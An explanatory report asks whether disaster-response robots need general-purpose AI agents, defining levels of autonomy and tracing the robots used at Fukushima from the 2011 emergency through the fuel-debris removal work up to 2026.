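# Can disaster-response and hazardous-environment robots succeed without general-purpose AI agents?

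## What hazardous work asks of a robot, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

Hazardous-environment robots work where people would be hurt, such as in damaged nuclear reactors, collapsed buildings, mines and burning structures, or near bombs and gas leaks. Disaster-response robots do this work during or soon after an emergency. Most have had a human operator, connected by cable or radio, and software that did a few specific things.

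A general-purpose model is a single AI model, trained on broad data, that people can apply to many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. It becomes a general-purpose agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it choose and carry out its own steps. Some proposals would keep general-purpose agents out of high-stakes work, or allow them only in safer domains. Disaster response is a hard case for such a rule because the stakes are high, but keeping robots out also kills people. The rule would do little harm if narrower systems can do the dangerous jobs. Otherwise, people may die because no machine reached them, and so may workers who go in because no machine can.

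The question is now practical. By November 2026, general language models ranked first and second among the robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had tested them as controllers of a simulated humanoid.

### Three things "general" can mean

A robot can be called "general" because its body is usable for many jobs, because its software copes with many situations, or because it can take a goal and work out for itself what to do. It can have any one of these traits without the other two.

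Suppose water is pouring into the basement of a damaged plant, and the robot's builders never saw the make of valve that would stop it. An operator could close the valve by remotely controlling a two-armed robot with hands, using the camera feed to steer a hand to the wheel and turn it. The same robot could then open a door or pick up a drill. Its software contains nothing about valves and has no goals.

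A machine might have one motorised clamp on a short arm that can only turn handwheels. If its controller can find and grip a wheel of any size, at any height, even if it is rusted or half behind a pipe, the software handles many situations even though the body is very limited and the machine's only task is to close the valve in front of it and then stop.

Finally, suppose a planner directs that clamp with the goal of stopping the flooding, and the controller is replaced with one that recognises only one pattern of wheel. The clamp cannot grip the unfamiliar valve, but the planner can follow the pipe upstream, look for a valve that fits, and close that one. A planner can therefore adapt its next step even when the arm it directs cannot handle unfamiliar parts. The separation is not perfect, since anything that pursues a goal through changing circumstances needs some ability to cope with them.

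Regulators also have reason to distinguish these properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) scores AI systems separately for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, on scales that run up to five. A Waymo self-driving car gets four for both autonomy and goal complexity but two for generality, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 gets three for generality but only two for autonomy. The paper also scores efficacy, meaning how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. Even a narrow robot can score high on efficacy, so some of the danger in a powerful machine comes from its body and would remain if its software were simple.

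A narrow system is a robot and its software, built or trained for a bounded set of tasks and unable to take on others until someone re-engineers or retrains it. Narrowness comes in degrees and is often an advantage. In the doctoral thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) reasons that because people are adaptable and purpose-built machines are competitive, a humanoid must also be adaptable to be worth using. When the job is known in advance and there is time to build a machine for it, a general-purpose body may have little to offer.

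### Who supplies the generality: from teleoperation to missions without an operator

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot's movements from a distance. The person supplies the generality, since they can recognise a valve under dust, notice a locking pin, or think of using a length of pipe as a lever. A teleoperated robot can therefore do jobs that nobody foresaw, with no AI on board, as long as its body is capable of them, the operator receives its camera images, and it receives the operator's commands.

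A robot at the other end of the range completes its entire mission without human intervention. Engineers first defined levels of autonomy for undersea teleoperation, and, as *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes, no single scale has become universal since. Papers also use the terms differently. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) treats supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation, whereas *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019) contrasts the two.

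In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out steps itself while a person sets targets, watches and corrects. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* describes four levels of this arrangement. At the lowest level, the person specifies a target state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it. At the next two levels, the robot performs entry-level and then specialist tasks, both under continuous supervision. The robot has the reliability of a human expert only at the top level.

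In a valve task at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency, people found the valve and judged the grip, and software adapted the hand's movements to the valve's position. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that one operator drove the robot Momaro roughly into place. Another marked the valve's position and orientation in a three-dimensional display, then started a series of prepared movements that the software fitted to the mark. The hand opened and moved in front of the valve. A camera in the hand showed whether the two lined up, and the operator corrected the position if they did not. The wrist turned as far as it could one way, the fingers closed, and the wrist turned back. The wrist could turn only 286 degrees and the task required 360, so the hand let go and repeated the sequence. Momaro turned the valve in both of its runs, though in one of them a fingertip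 slipped into the valve and was damaged as the hand pulled away.

Momaro's movements fall short of task-level autonomy, which means doing one assigned task unaided, such as opening a door. Mission-level autonomy is a large step further. It means deciding which tasks to do and in what order, such as whether to open that door at all or search the corridor first. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) reports that search and rescue robots in use at the time were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous, and that robots that could search a bounded area by themselves and alert the operator when they found something existed only as experiments.

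Two more terms help in judging how much autonomy a job needs. Coverage is the share of situations on a mission that the robot's own software can handle. Operator fallback is the operator's ability to take over in the rest, which *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) calls "uncovered" situations. Even a robot with high coverage can need help on most missions. If its software can handle 98 per cent of situations, and a mission consists of 50 situations that are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all 50 without help is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. A gap in coverage may only delay the mission by a few minutes if an operator is connected, but it can end the mission if the link is down.

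### Four kinds of robot software

A hand-programmed behaviour is a sequence of movements and checks that a person has written out. It takes in sensor readings and the position of a known object, which may come from an automatic detector or an operator's mark, and outputs movements calculated from that position. A robot programmed this way can do only the tasks in its library. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) give the usual view in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, that explicit programming is efficient in structured, predictable surroundings but adapts poorly because somebody has to reprogram the robot. How much that matters depends on how long reprogramming takes. Calvert built an editor that lets an expert change a humanoid's behaviour while the robot is running, and reports that it took under two hours of active work to go from an empty sequence to the robot first passing unaided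 through a new type of door. Two hours matters little in a long clean-up but could be too long for someone trapped under a building, and the expert has to be there.

Narrowly trained neural controllers replace the written sequence with a network trained for one job. They turn measurements such as joint angles or camera images into motor commands, and they can't be used for anything outside that job. Within it, they can be quite flexible. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation for a Soft Robotic Hand from Human Demonstration* (2016), a soft-fingered hand learned to turn the lever of a gas valve. At one position along the lever, the network pushed with the thumb; at another, it moved the thumb out of the way and pushed with the index finger. Simple hand-designed motions failed to adapt in this way. The controller in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also rotated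 a valve, and a trial counted as a success if the valve ended within 15 degrees of its target. The same approach can work for heavy machinery. In *Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a controller learned in simulation to move the arm of a Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine, and then ran on the real one, though someone else still has to choose what to demolish.

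A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines such models as generating the control commands directly, which excludes systems that only pick from a set of ready-made skills. The difference matters on an unfamiliar site, where a task may call for a skill that isn't in the set. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems with a fixed set cannot do such a task, however good the planner is. People can ask a vision-language-action model for anything they can put into words, and the hope is that training on many tasks will carry over to new ones. Teaching it a particular skill can still take a lot of labour and hundreds of recordings, which few people have for a site like a wrecked reactor. A roboticist interviewed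 in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

A general-purpose agent can be given a goal, such as stopping a leak, and left to work out the steps. It draws on whatever images, readings and documents its users connect, and on the results of its own earlier actions. Its outputs depend on what it is connected to. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models set motor torques, write control programs, train new controllers, and instruct controllers that others had already trained. Performance depended heavily on which of these methods a model used. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) compares such an agent to a puppeteer who can pick up any robot with an internet connection, whereas most robot software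 today is customised to one type of machine. Isola also names two drawbacks that matter for disaster work: delay between commands, part of it from the internet link, and reliability that may fall below that of established robotic systems.

A robot can combine these kinds of software. An agent can direct a vision-language-action model, a hand-programmed sequence can use a neural controller for a movement that is hard to program, and a person can direct any of them. So a rule against general-purpose agents need not exclude general-purpose models. For example, a vision-language-action model that turns the valve an operator has pointed out is a general-purpose model, but it has no open-ended goal.

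### What makes the sites hard

Hazardous sites put several difficulties in a robot's way, often at once:

- Radiation: it damages semiconductor electronics, and *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) adds that nobody has properly surveyed many of the radiation fields.
- Rubble: it blocks, tips and traps machines, and in 2020 autonomous work in or near collapsed buildings was still a major challenge, according to *Using an Automated Heterogeneous Robotic System for Radiation Surveys* (2020).
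- Smoke: it hides the scene from cameras and confuses laser scanners, and the fire behind it can destroy the robot.
- Water: it shorts out electronics, hides the floor and blocks most radio signals.
- Lost communications: thick concrete and long tunnels cut off radio, and a trailing cable can snag.
- Unknown layout: drawings predate the damage, and satellite positioning does not work indoors.

*HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024) reports that one reason rescue operations do not use more robots is a lack of confidence that they will be dependable across varied disaster sites.

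### Four tests of success

A robot succeeds at hazardous work if it completes the task soon enough to matter, is not lost, and does not require people to go in after it.

A robot does its task by changing the site or bringing back the information someone needed. Gao and colleagues stress that a plausible sequence of actions does not prove that anything has happened. For example, a gripper can close without grasping anything, and if a valve's stem is broken, turning its wheel will not stop the water.

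A robot's response time runs from when the need arises, so it includes any months that engineers then spend designing the machine or training its software. A purpose-built robot that takes three years to develop may be ideal for a clean-up lasting decades, but it would come too late for a person trapped under a collapsed house.

How much it matters to lose a robot depends partly on its price. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) assigns each dangerous patch of ground a lethality, the probability that a robot fails on entering it, and plans for a team in which robots can fail. Losing a cheap scout may be worthwhile if it sends back a map. A large machine stuck in the only corridor is a worse loss because it also blocks whatever comes next.

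Sending people in includes sending them to free the robot, finish its job, or clear its path beforehand. Help from a distance does not count against the robot, so one that a person steers through every movement from a safe room can pass all four tests. Even a fully autonomous robot fails the last test if a crew has to go in and carry it out.

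## The Fukushima emergency of 2011: borrowed robots and human operators

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three reactors that were running shut down, but their fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. Within an hour a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, cutting power to the plant's pumps, instruments and lights. Fuel melted in all three reactors. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel then exploded, wrecking three reactor buildings by 15 March and scattering highly radioactive rubble around them.

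The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed machines to clear that rubble and, inside the buildings, to open doors, film, take samples and measure radiation. *Nuclearized Robotics*, Kawatsuma's review from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), counts more than 20 robots and dozens of operations up to mid-December 2011. Two robots did not return. Radiation caused no accidents, although the borrowed American machines were not designed for a nuclear disaster.

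### The machines by job

Every machine in the table below worked by remote control. The dates come mainly from Kawatsuma's log, Asama (2012) in *Robot & Remote-Controlled Machine Technology for Response against Accident*, and Asama (2014) in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*. Hajime Asama, a University of Tokyo roboticist, chaired the task force that Japanese robot researchers formed after the accident.

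| Machine | First use in 2011 | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned backhoes and dump trucks | 6 April | Clear rubble outdoors | About 20,000 cubic metres removed by November |
| T-Hawk (small US aircraft) | 10 April (Asama) or 14 April (Kawatsuma) | Film from the air | Video of the damaged reactor buildings |
| PackBot (US) | 17 April | Open doors, film and measure indoors | First video and radiation readings from inside units 1 to 3 |
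| Talon (US) | 2 May | Map radiation outdoors | Hot spots around units 1 to 3 |
| Brokk demolition machines (Sweden) and a Bobcat loader | 10 May | Clear the truck entrance of unit 3 | Contaminated concrete removed |
| Quince (Japan) | 24 June | Install a water gauge, then survey upper floors | Gauge not installed; later surveys of units 2 and 3 |
| Warrior (US) | 1 July | Clean a floor in unit 3 | Small drop in radiation |
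| JAEA-3 (Japan) | 23 September | Find radiation sources in unit 2 | Strong gamma rays traced to a block-filled opening in the concrete shield |

The construction machines did the most work by volume. Japan had already used unmanned diggers after the 1991 eruption of Mount Unzen, so neither the equipment nor the method was new. Remote operators loaded rubble into containers with a backhoe's grab and drove the containers away on tracked dump trucks. In June 2013, the contractor Kajima announced that it had fully automated the most repetitive part of the work at unit 3, hauling containers about a kilometre to storage.

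Work inside the buildings was much less predictable. The PackBot is a 40-kilogram tracked robot with an arm, known for bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* translates posts by one of its drivers, who signed as S.H. On 10 May, S.H. drove a PackBot into unit 3, pushed rubble aside with its arm and body, and got it through double doors. On 3 June, in unit 1, the crew found steam coming up around a pipe and measured about 3,200 millisieverts an hour there. An hour there would have given a person 32 times the 100-millisievert emergency limit that applied when the accident began.

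The crew repeatedly used the robots for tasks they weren't designed for. They sampled contamination by taping filter paper around a balled-up plastic bag and putting the ball in the gripper. They turned the much larger Warrior into a vacuum cleaner by wiring a hose nozzle to its arm. S.H. reported that vacuuming cut radiation by about a tenth on average, while Asama judged that it had little effect. The PackBot's compass was unreliable indoors, so the operators navigated from their memory of the building, which they knew down to its individual cables and pipes. The robots had fairly versatile bodies and very simple software, and the people supplied the judgement.

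That arrangement had drawbacks. The operators used a game controller while wearing up to five pairs of gloves, and had to switch between driving the robot and moving its arm. Sometimes they had to do this halfway up a staircase, where the arm's position kept the robot from tipping over. In training, a Warrior slid down some stairs and punched a hole in a wall. Software that kept a robot balanced on stairs would have helped a good deal, but that is a single, narrow skill. The crew also had to work near the reactors, at times inside a shielded truck, because the plant had no communications network that let them operate the robots from somewhere safer. On 23 June a man from their company's headquarters moved the warning cones and drove a truck over the cable to two PackBots, interrupting the link two or three times. If the cable had broken, both robots would have been stranded.

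The robots mostly gathered information, which people then used to do the hands-on work. In early May, after several PackBot surveys, twelve workers went into unit 1 to install ventilation, four at a time in ten-minute shifts, according to Physics Today's *Fukushima workers enter nuclear reactor building* (2011).

### The loss of the first Quince

Quince was the Japanese robot best suited to the reactor buildings. It weighed 26 kilograms and had four swivelling, tracked legs that let it climb stairs. Two universities and a rescue-robot institute had developed it to survey the scenes of chemical, nuclear and similar disasters. Radio signals did not reach it inside the buildings, so its developers fitted a communication cable. They also added a dosimeter and extra cameras.

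Quince's first mission, on 24 June, was to lower a water gauge into a flooded basement. The robot got stuck on a stair landing, the gauge's cable jammed, and workers had to retrieve the robot. S.H. wrote that another company's employees installed a water gauge by hand, faster and with little exposure. Better driving software might have got Quince around the landing, but it would not have freed the cable. On 8 July, Quince surveyed unit 2 up to the third floor. On 26 July, in unit 3, it could not physically get past debris on the stairs.

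On 20 October operators sent Quince into unit 2 again, to check conditions where TEPCO planned to install equipment for the containment vessel, the sealed shell around the reactor. Trailing a communication cable, the robot climbed to the fifth floor and completed the survey without anyone having to go in. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported readings from 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor to 40 on the third. On the way down the cable snagged and was damaged, and Quince, which had no backup radio, lost contact on the third floor. *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* reports that workers abandoned it because the radiation was too high for them to retrieve it.

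The developers changed the hardware, but a person still steered the robots. Nuclear Engineering International describes an automatic winder that reels in the cable as the robot returns, and a video feed that lets the operator watch it. The next two Quinces also carried radios, so that if one shut down, the other could drive up and restart it. According to Asama's log, Quince 2 was on the fifth floor of unit 2 on 27 February 2012 and surveyed all five floors again that June.

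Of all the failures that year, this is the one that more autonomy might most plausibly have prevented. A robot that noticed the dead link and retraced its route might have returned, if it could first have detached itself from the snagged cable. But retracing a recorded route and releasing a cable are both narrow functions. Kawatsuma does not name the two robots that failed to return. Quince was one, and the other may have been a T-Hawk that had engine-control trouble at unit 2 on 24 June, a fault that has little to do with general-purpose software.

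### Five weeks to the first entry

The first PackBot entered a reactor building 37 days after the earthquake. Many people in Japan wondered why a country famous for its robots had to borrow them, and some asked why Honda had not sent Asimo, its walking humanoid. Tech Wire Asia's *Honda shows smarter robot, helps in nuclear crisis* reports that Honda's president, Takanobu Ito, said Asimo could not manoeuvre in rubble and that radiation would make its electronics malfunction. Honda spent six months turning some of Asimo's technology into a single-purpose mechanical arm that opens and closes valves.

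Japan had also built robots specifically for nuclear emergencies, after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokai in 1999. Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada (2012), in *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima-Daiichi accident*, report that these robots could not work when they were needed. JAEA's machines had sat in their containers without maintenance or trained operators, and some of their parts were no longer on sale. Once JAEA understood the conditions at Fukushima, it concluded that the machines would have been unsuitable anyway. *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower* cites a Kyodo News report that the programme had stalled partly because TEPCO and the government preferred to stress how safe nuclear plants were. Asama says that most other Japanese robots were researchers' prototypes that had never become products.

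The American company iRobot donated two PackBot and two Warrior robots within a week of the earthquake, and its engineers trained Japanese operators the week after. TEPCO did not start using the robots for another three weeks. In *Robot to the rescue* (2013), Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge set up in response to the accident, attributes the delay to operator training. The dates reported by IEEE Spectrum suggest that training was only part of the reason, though a TEPCO spokesman denied any delay.

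According to Asama, TEPCO did not know which robots existed or what they could do, and the makers did not know what the plant needed. Someone also had to work out whether the robots' electronics would survive the radiation. DARPA estimated that they would last at least several hours, except in the closest encounters with reactor fuel. Permission could also delay work. In May, missions stopped for a time because of a decision by Fukushima Prefecture, and S.H. noted that the PackBots' American radios technically broke Japanese law.

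The Japanese robots were delayed mainly by the work of adapting them. Quince's developers irradiated its components to see which would fail, simplified the controls for novices, and delivered it on 20 June. JAEA-3, rebuilt from one of the old emergency robots, was ready by the end of May but first went in on 23 September. The original plan was to control it from a shielded vehicle in unit 2's truck entrance, but the radiation there was too high for the operators. A crew would instead have to carry everything through the turbine building, past an opening 70 centimetres wide, so engineers split the system into parts that one or two people could lift and reconnect while wearing several pairs of gloves.

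Software that handled doors and stairs by itself would have shortened the training, perhaps by a lot, but people would still have had to ship the robots and obtain the permits, and JAEA-3 still would not have fit through the turbine building.

### The lessons: an organisation, a mock-up and a system

Kawatsuma and colleagues list organisation, the scheme of operation and "systemization" as the main lessons of the response. Kawatsuma's review says the plant needed a whole system, of which a robot is only one part. The other parts include a shielded place to sit, a communications link, spare parts, and a way to clean the robot, since a contaminated robot exposes its operators to radiation. The review also calls for a specialised organisation whose operators train in a mock-up, a full-size replica of the site. S.H.'s team had improvised a mock-up by practising on the stairs of the less damaged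 unit 5 and in their own ruined office.

Asama points to Germany and France, which in 1977 and 1988 founded organisations that keep robots and regularly trained crews and can get them to a nuclear accident within 24 hours. Asama adds that regular use, for instance in plant maintenance, is the key to keeping emergency robots ready, because disasters alone are too small a market to sustain them. The post-1999 robots, which fell out of use, support this view.

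Satoshi Tadokoro, one of Quince's developers, agreed that users and researchers understood each other too little. In *Fukushima's Radioactivity-Proof Cleanup Robot*, he dismisses as theoretical the question of whether robots should be humanoid or autonomous, and asks only that they be useful.

Even with better organisation, a crew that needed the full 24 hours to arrive would have been too late for unit 1, which exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, almost exactly 24 hours after the plant lost power. The crew would still have had nearly two days before unit 3 exploded.

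### The first 24 hours

No robot was available during that first day, and people did by hand what motors normally did. TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi* (2012) describes this work. On the evening of 11 March, five operators went into the dark reactor building of unit 1 with flashlights and opened five valves so that a diesel pump could inject cooling water once the reactor's pressure fell. At unit 2, ten operators took an hour to open one valve that a motor opens in about 24 seconds, working in shifts at the top of a ladder to turn a stiff wheel. Others carried fuel to the pump in half-litre containers.

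By 02:30 the pressure in unit 1's containment vessel was more than 1.5 times its maximum operating pressure. To lower it, operators had to release radioactive steam and gas through a vent line whose valves no longer had power. They waited until just after 09:00, when the last nearby residents had left. Two operators then climbed to the second floor and opened the first valve a quarter of the way. Each received a dose of about 25 millisieverts.

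A second pair went down to the basement room that holds the suppression chamber, a ring-shaped tank below the reactor. According to The Japan Times (2014), one of them, Hideyoshi Endo, was still about 30 metres from the valve when he saw his meter pass its maximum of 1,000 millisieverts an hour. He pulled his colleague's arm and they turned back. The trip lasted eight minutes, and they received doses of 89 and 95 millisieverts. The shift supervisor called off the third team.

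Pratt uses this retreat to argue for a more versatile robot. He told Reuters that the robots from America could only observe, when the plant needed one that could go in and work the valves. Robohub quotes him as saying that the explosions would not have happened if it had been possible to vent the reactors in the first 24 hours.

The point about the valves is hard to dispute, but TEPCO's record does not fully support the claim about the explosions. After Endo's team turned back, workers found a portable compressor in a contractor's office, brought it over by crane truck and used it to open a larger valve from outside the building. Pressure in the vessel fell at about 14:30, which TEPCO took as a sign that venting had worked, but the building still exploded an hour later. If a robot had opened the valve that Endo's team could not, venting would have started about five hours earlier. That might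 have been enough to prevent the explosion, but fuel was already melting by 07:00, and a robot would also have had to wait for the evacuation.

To gain those hours, the robot and a trained crew would have had to be at the plant already. The robot would have had to cross a corridor blocked by fallen tool racks and pools of seawater, pass through the airlock doors, go down the stairs in the dark, follow a catwalk to the valve, and grip and turn its handle. In June 2012 TEPCO measured up to 10,300 millisieverts an hour near the suppression chamber, so the electronics would have needed to tolerate a high dose. The operators could not talk to colleagues inside the building, so the robot would have needed its own cable, or enough autonomy to finish a step when the link dropped.

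No robot at Fukushima in 2011 could have done all of that, but most of what was missing was hardware: legs or tracks for the stairs, a strong arm, and radiation tolerance. The goal was already set, and the operators had reviewed the valves' order, locations and heights several times before anyone left the control room. A person at the controls could have supplied the judgement, as the PackBot crews did a month later.

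A simpler robot might also have been useful earlier. At 17:50 on 11 March, operators going to check a water gauge on the fourth floor of unit 1 turned back at the airlock because of the radiation. The gauge belonged to a backup cooling system that the emergency centre believed was running, and the plant's superintendent did not seriously suspect otherwise until around midnight. If a stair-climbing robot with a camera, such as Quince, had been on site with its crew, it could perhaps have read the gauge six hours before that.

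Keeping the generators out of the basement would have been a cheaper precaution, and Scientific American's opinion piece *The Robots Who Could Have Saved Fukushima Are Coming* argues that it would have averted the whole crisis. It is probably the better investment against a foreseen flood. Pratt is concerned with disasters that nobody has foreseen. Even for those, Pratt wanted human operators to choose the tasks and decide their order, and robots with just enough autonomy for small tasks, such as turning a valve during a break in communications.

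## Removing melted fuel at Fukushima: purpose-built machines, 2017 to 2026

Unlike the emergency of 2011, the clean-up will take decades, so engineers have time to build a machine for each task. Narrow systems should therefore have a better chance of succeeding here than in other dangerous work.

The hardest part is the fuel debris, which is reactor fuel that melted, mixed with metal and concrete, and solidified. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed* (2025) reports an estimated 880 tonnes in units 1 to 3. By October 2026 TEPCO had removed less than a gram.

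In each of these units, the fuel sat in a steel pressure vessel, which stands on a hollow concrete cylinder called the pedestal. Both are inside the containment vessel. Some of the fuel melted through the bottom of the pressure vessel and fell towards the pedestal floor. The routes it took and where most of it ended up are still unclear, according to *The Decommissioning Research and Development Plan for FY2026* from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which funds much of the research.

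People cannot enter unit 2's containment vessel to inspect it. TEPCO (2026) gives dose rates of about 7 to 70 grays an hour inside, and at the higher rate a person would probably receive a fatal dose within five minutes. Machines have to enter through openings that the plant's designers made for other purposes. At unit 2, TEPCO uses a hatch through which workers once removed control-rod equipment. Each machine has to start from a sealed metal box joined to the hatch so that radioactive dust doesn't escape.

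### A different probe for each way in

The International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID), which develops much of the equipment, designed separate probes for each reactor. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) shows several of them. The crawler for unit 1 passed through a narrow pipe as a straight rod, then changed shape to drive. The probe for unit 2 was a long rod with a camera hanging from the end. Unit 3's containment vessel was partly flooded, so its probe was a small submersible with thrusters. TEPCO sent an underwater robot into a reactor in July 2017 (*Underwater robot probes inside Fukushima reactor*, The Express Tribune, 2017). In February 2019, a probe with a gripper reached the bottom of unit 2 and prodded material there that probably contained fuel (*Robot squeezes suspected nuclear fuel debris in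 Fukushima reactor*, The Verge).

Some probes got stuck, and operators abandoned them. In April 2015 a shape-changing crawler got stuck in unit 1. In February 2017 a scorpion-shaped robot stopped on its way into unit 2's pedestal when deposits jammed one of its tracks. The operators cut the cable in both cases.

Asama attributes the robots' failures at the plant directly to lost communications, operator mistakes and radiation damage. These were more likely because most of the machines were prototypes and nobody knew what the sites looked like. More autonomy could plausibly help with lost communications and operator mistakes, as it might have with the first Quince. Asama lists more modest remedies, including backup radio links, operator training, better displays, and mechanical parts that work without semiconductors.

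Radiation damage is harder to fix with software. Asama exposed four fisheye cameras to a gamma source, and they failed after absorbing between 141 and 224 grays. At 70 grays an hour, the weakest would have lasted about two hours. Software can help a robot get out after its cameras fail, but the robot cannot do much surveying without them.

Many robots are too large to fit through the openings. In April 2026 TEPCO published the first radiation measurements from inside any of the melted-down reactors, according to China Daily's *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor* (2026). The way into unit 2's reactor was an old water-gauge pipe with a nominal bore of 25 millimetres, too narrow for a humanoid or four-legged robot, however capable its software.

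Small drones have been among the most productive of the recent probes. Over a few days in March 2026, TEPCO made 21 drone flights inside unit 3's containment vessel and used the footage to build a three-dimensional map. Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026), which draws on the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, reports that the map showed a hole up to three metres across in the bottom of the pressure vessel, where the steel is 14 centimetres thick. TEPCO plans to use the hole to remove debris, so the flights may have changed the plan for a job that will take decades.

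### Two samples weighing less than a gram

TEPCO took its first debris samples from unit 2 with a telescopic device, which Insurance Journal (2024) compares to a fishing rod with a claw. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), the crew first cleared the way in by pushing back deposits behind the hatch with water jets, cutting through cables with an abrasive jet, and moving the cut cables aside with a rod. They then pushed the device in with a string of pipes and adjusted its position by hand on site. Once the device was inside the pedestal, the operators lowered a gripper through a gap in a platform to the debris below.

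Most of the problems were basic. On 22 August 2024 the crew found that they had lined up the push pipes in the wrong order, and TEPCO called off the attempt. The trial began on 10 September, but a week later the cameras at the tip stopped sending pictures. The crew had to pull the device back and replace the cameras before trying again in late October. A checklist might have prevented the first problem, and tougher cameras might have prevented the second.

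The first piece came out on 7 November 2024 and, according to METI's *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, weighed about 0.693 grams and measured about 9 by 7 millimetres. For the second attempt, TEPCO wanted debris from a different spot. TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2025) identifies a second gap in the platform, farther in, that earlier surveys could not examine in detail. The second piece came out on 22 April 2025 and weighed about 0.187 grams. Together the samples weigh 0.88 grams, or one billionth of the estimated total.

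The samples are small but useful. METI reports that the first piece is full of voids and breaks up easily, which the designers of cutting and collecting tools need to know. The telescopic device therefore worked, but it had almost no autonomy and needed workers beside the hatch to line it up, so it only partly met the aim of keeping people out.

### The 22-metre arm

A much larger machine, a robotic arm for unit 2, was supposed to come first. Particle.news' *TEPCO Unveils 22-Meter Robot Arm for Fukushima Unit 2* gives 2021 as the original target and attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic.

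IRID had been working on the investigation since 2017. Its *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) traces the arm's design to technology that Veolia Nuclear Solutions, a British company, developed for maintaining fusion reactors by remote control. The arm is 22 metres long, moves on 18 axes and weighs 4.6 tonnes. Engineers began building it in the UK in autumn 2018 and shipped it to Japan in July 2021. It then went through nearly five years of tests, inspections and repairs, first at a shipyard in Kobe and then at a mock-up in Naraha, near the plant. IRID handed it over on 7 April 2026.

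The arm has to pass through the hatch with only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance, so its builders programmed its movements by hand in advance, leaving as little as possible to decide on the day. They repeatedly drove the arm through full-size replicas of the hatch and pipes and saved the movements that worked as programs. An operator in a remote control room uses a mouse to move the arm through a program while watching the joint angles, speed, camera pictures and a virtual model of the surroundings.

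A second machine, a pair of smaller arms inside the sealed box, does much of the work that the programs don't cover. An operator controls these arms by hand from a distance, and can use them to change the tools on the big arm, replace its cameras and put pieces of debris into containers. The machine can handle such varied tasks because a person controls it, much as the PackBots could in 2011.

TEPCO has also planned how to get the arm out if something breaks. Operators watch the electric current in each joint's motor for signs of trouble, so they can withdraw the arm before a fault develops. In tests, they could bring it back even when every camera had failed, using only the control program and the virtual model. If the tip jams, they can cut it off and end the survey. If the whole arm sticks, they would consider cutting it away and recovering the rest, which would take a long time.

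Most of the known setbacks since 2025 involved hardware. The February 2026 edition of TEPCO's report notes that during the mock-up tests, which finished in February 2025, engineers had to replace some of the arm's parts because they had deteriorated with age before the arm had done any work. Then some of its cameras proved less resistant to radiation than their manufacturer had specified, and spares were no longer available. METI (2025) records the decision to fit a different model, which moved the start to fiscal 2026. The new cameras meet their specification but still cannot survive the full dose planned for the job, so operators will have to swap them remotely as they fail. In spring 2026, water in a connector caused a communications error. In July, with the arm already at the reactor, the brake on one joint would not release, and TEPCO concluded that the joint's motor needed replacing.

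Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm finally went in on 2 October 2026. It will first use a high-pressure water jet to cut away rails and cables that block its path, then scan the inside of the pedestal in three dimensions. TEPCO is giving these two steps priority because it needs the scan to design later equipment. It expects them to take three or four months, so debris removal should begin in 2027. The arm will then collect debris, shoot video, and measure gamma rays and neutrons. TEPCO expects to collect only a few grams of debris, and the whole programme should last about half a year.

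### Spot and PackBot outside the containment vessel

The rest of the reactor buildings have rooms, doors and stairs built for people, and ordinary commercial robots can be useful there. Since 2022, decommissioning crews have used Spot, a four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for many kinds of inspection. It has filmed, measured radiation, scanned rooms and wiped surfaces for samples. It has also placed radio relays around the site to extend its own communications. One survey with Spot revealed broken windows and contamination in a unit's operation room.

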